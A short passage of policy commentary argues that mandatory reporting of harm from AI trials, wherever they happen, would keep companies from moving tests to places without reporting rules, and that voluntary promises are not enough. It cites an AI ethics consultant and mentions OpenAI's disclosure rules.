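A greater risk is that companies would keep testing but move the trials to countries without reporting rules or to testers bound by confidentiality agreements. A duty to report harm wherever the user lives, and whatever the company calls the trial, would make this harder. Voluntary promises probably won't be enough. Matsakis cited Reid Blackman, an AI ethics consultant, who called it "a hopeless strategy" to expect companies to make large financial sacrifices that the law does not require. OpenAI did adopt its disclosure rules voluntarily, but only after outsiders found the posts on the wiki.
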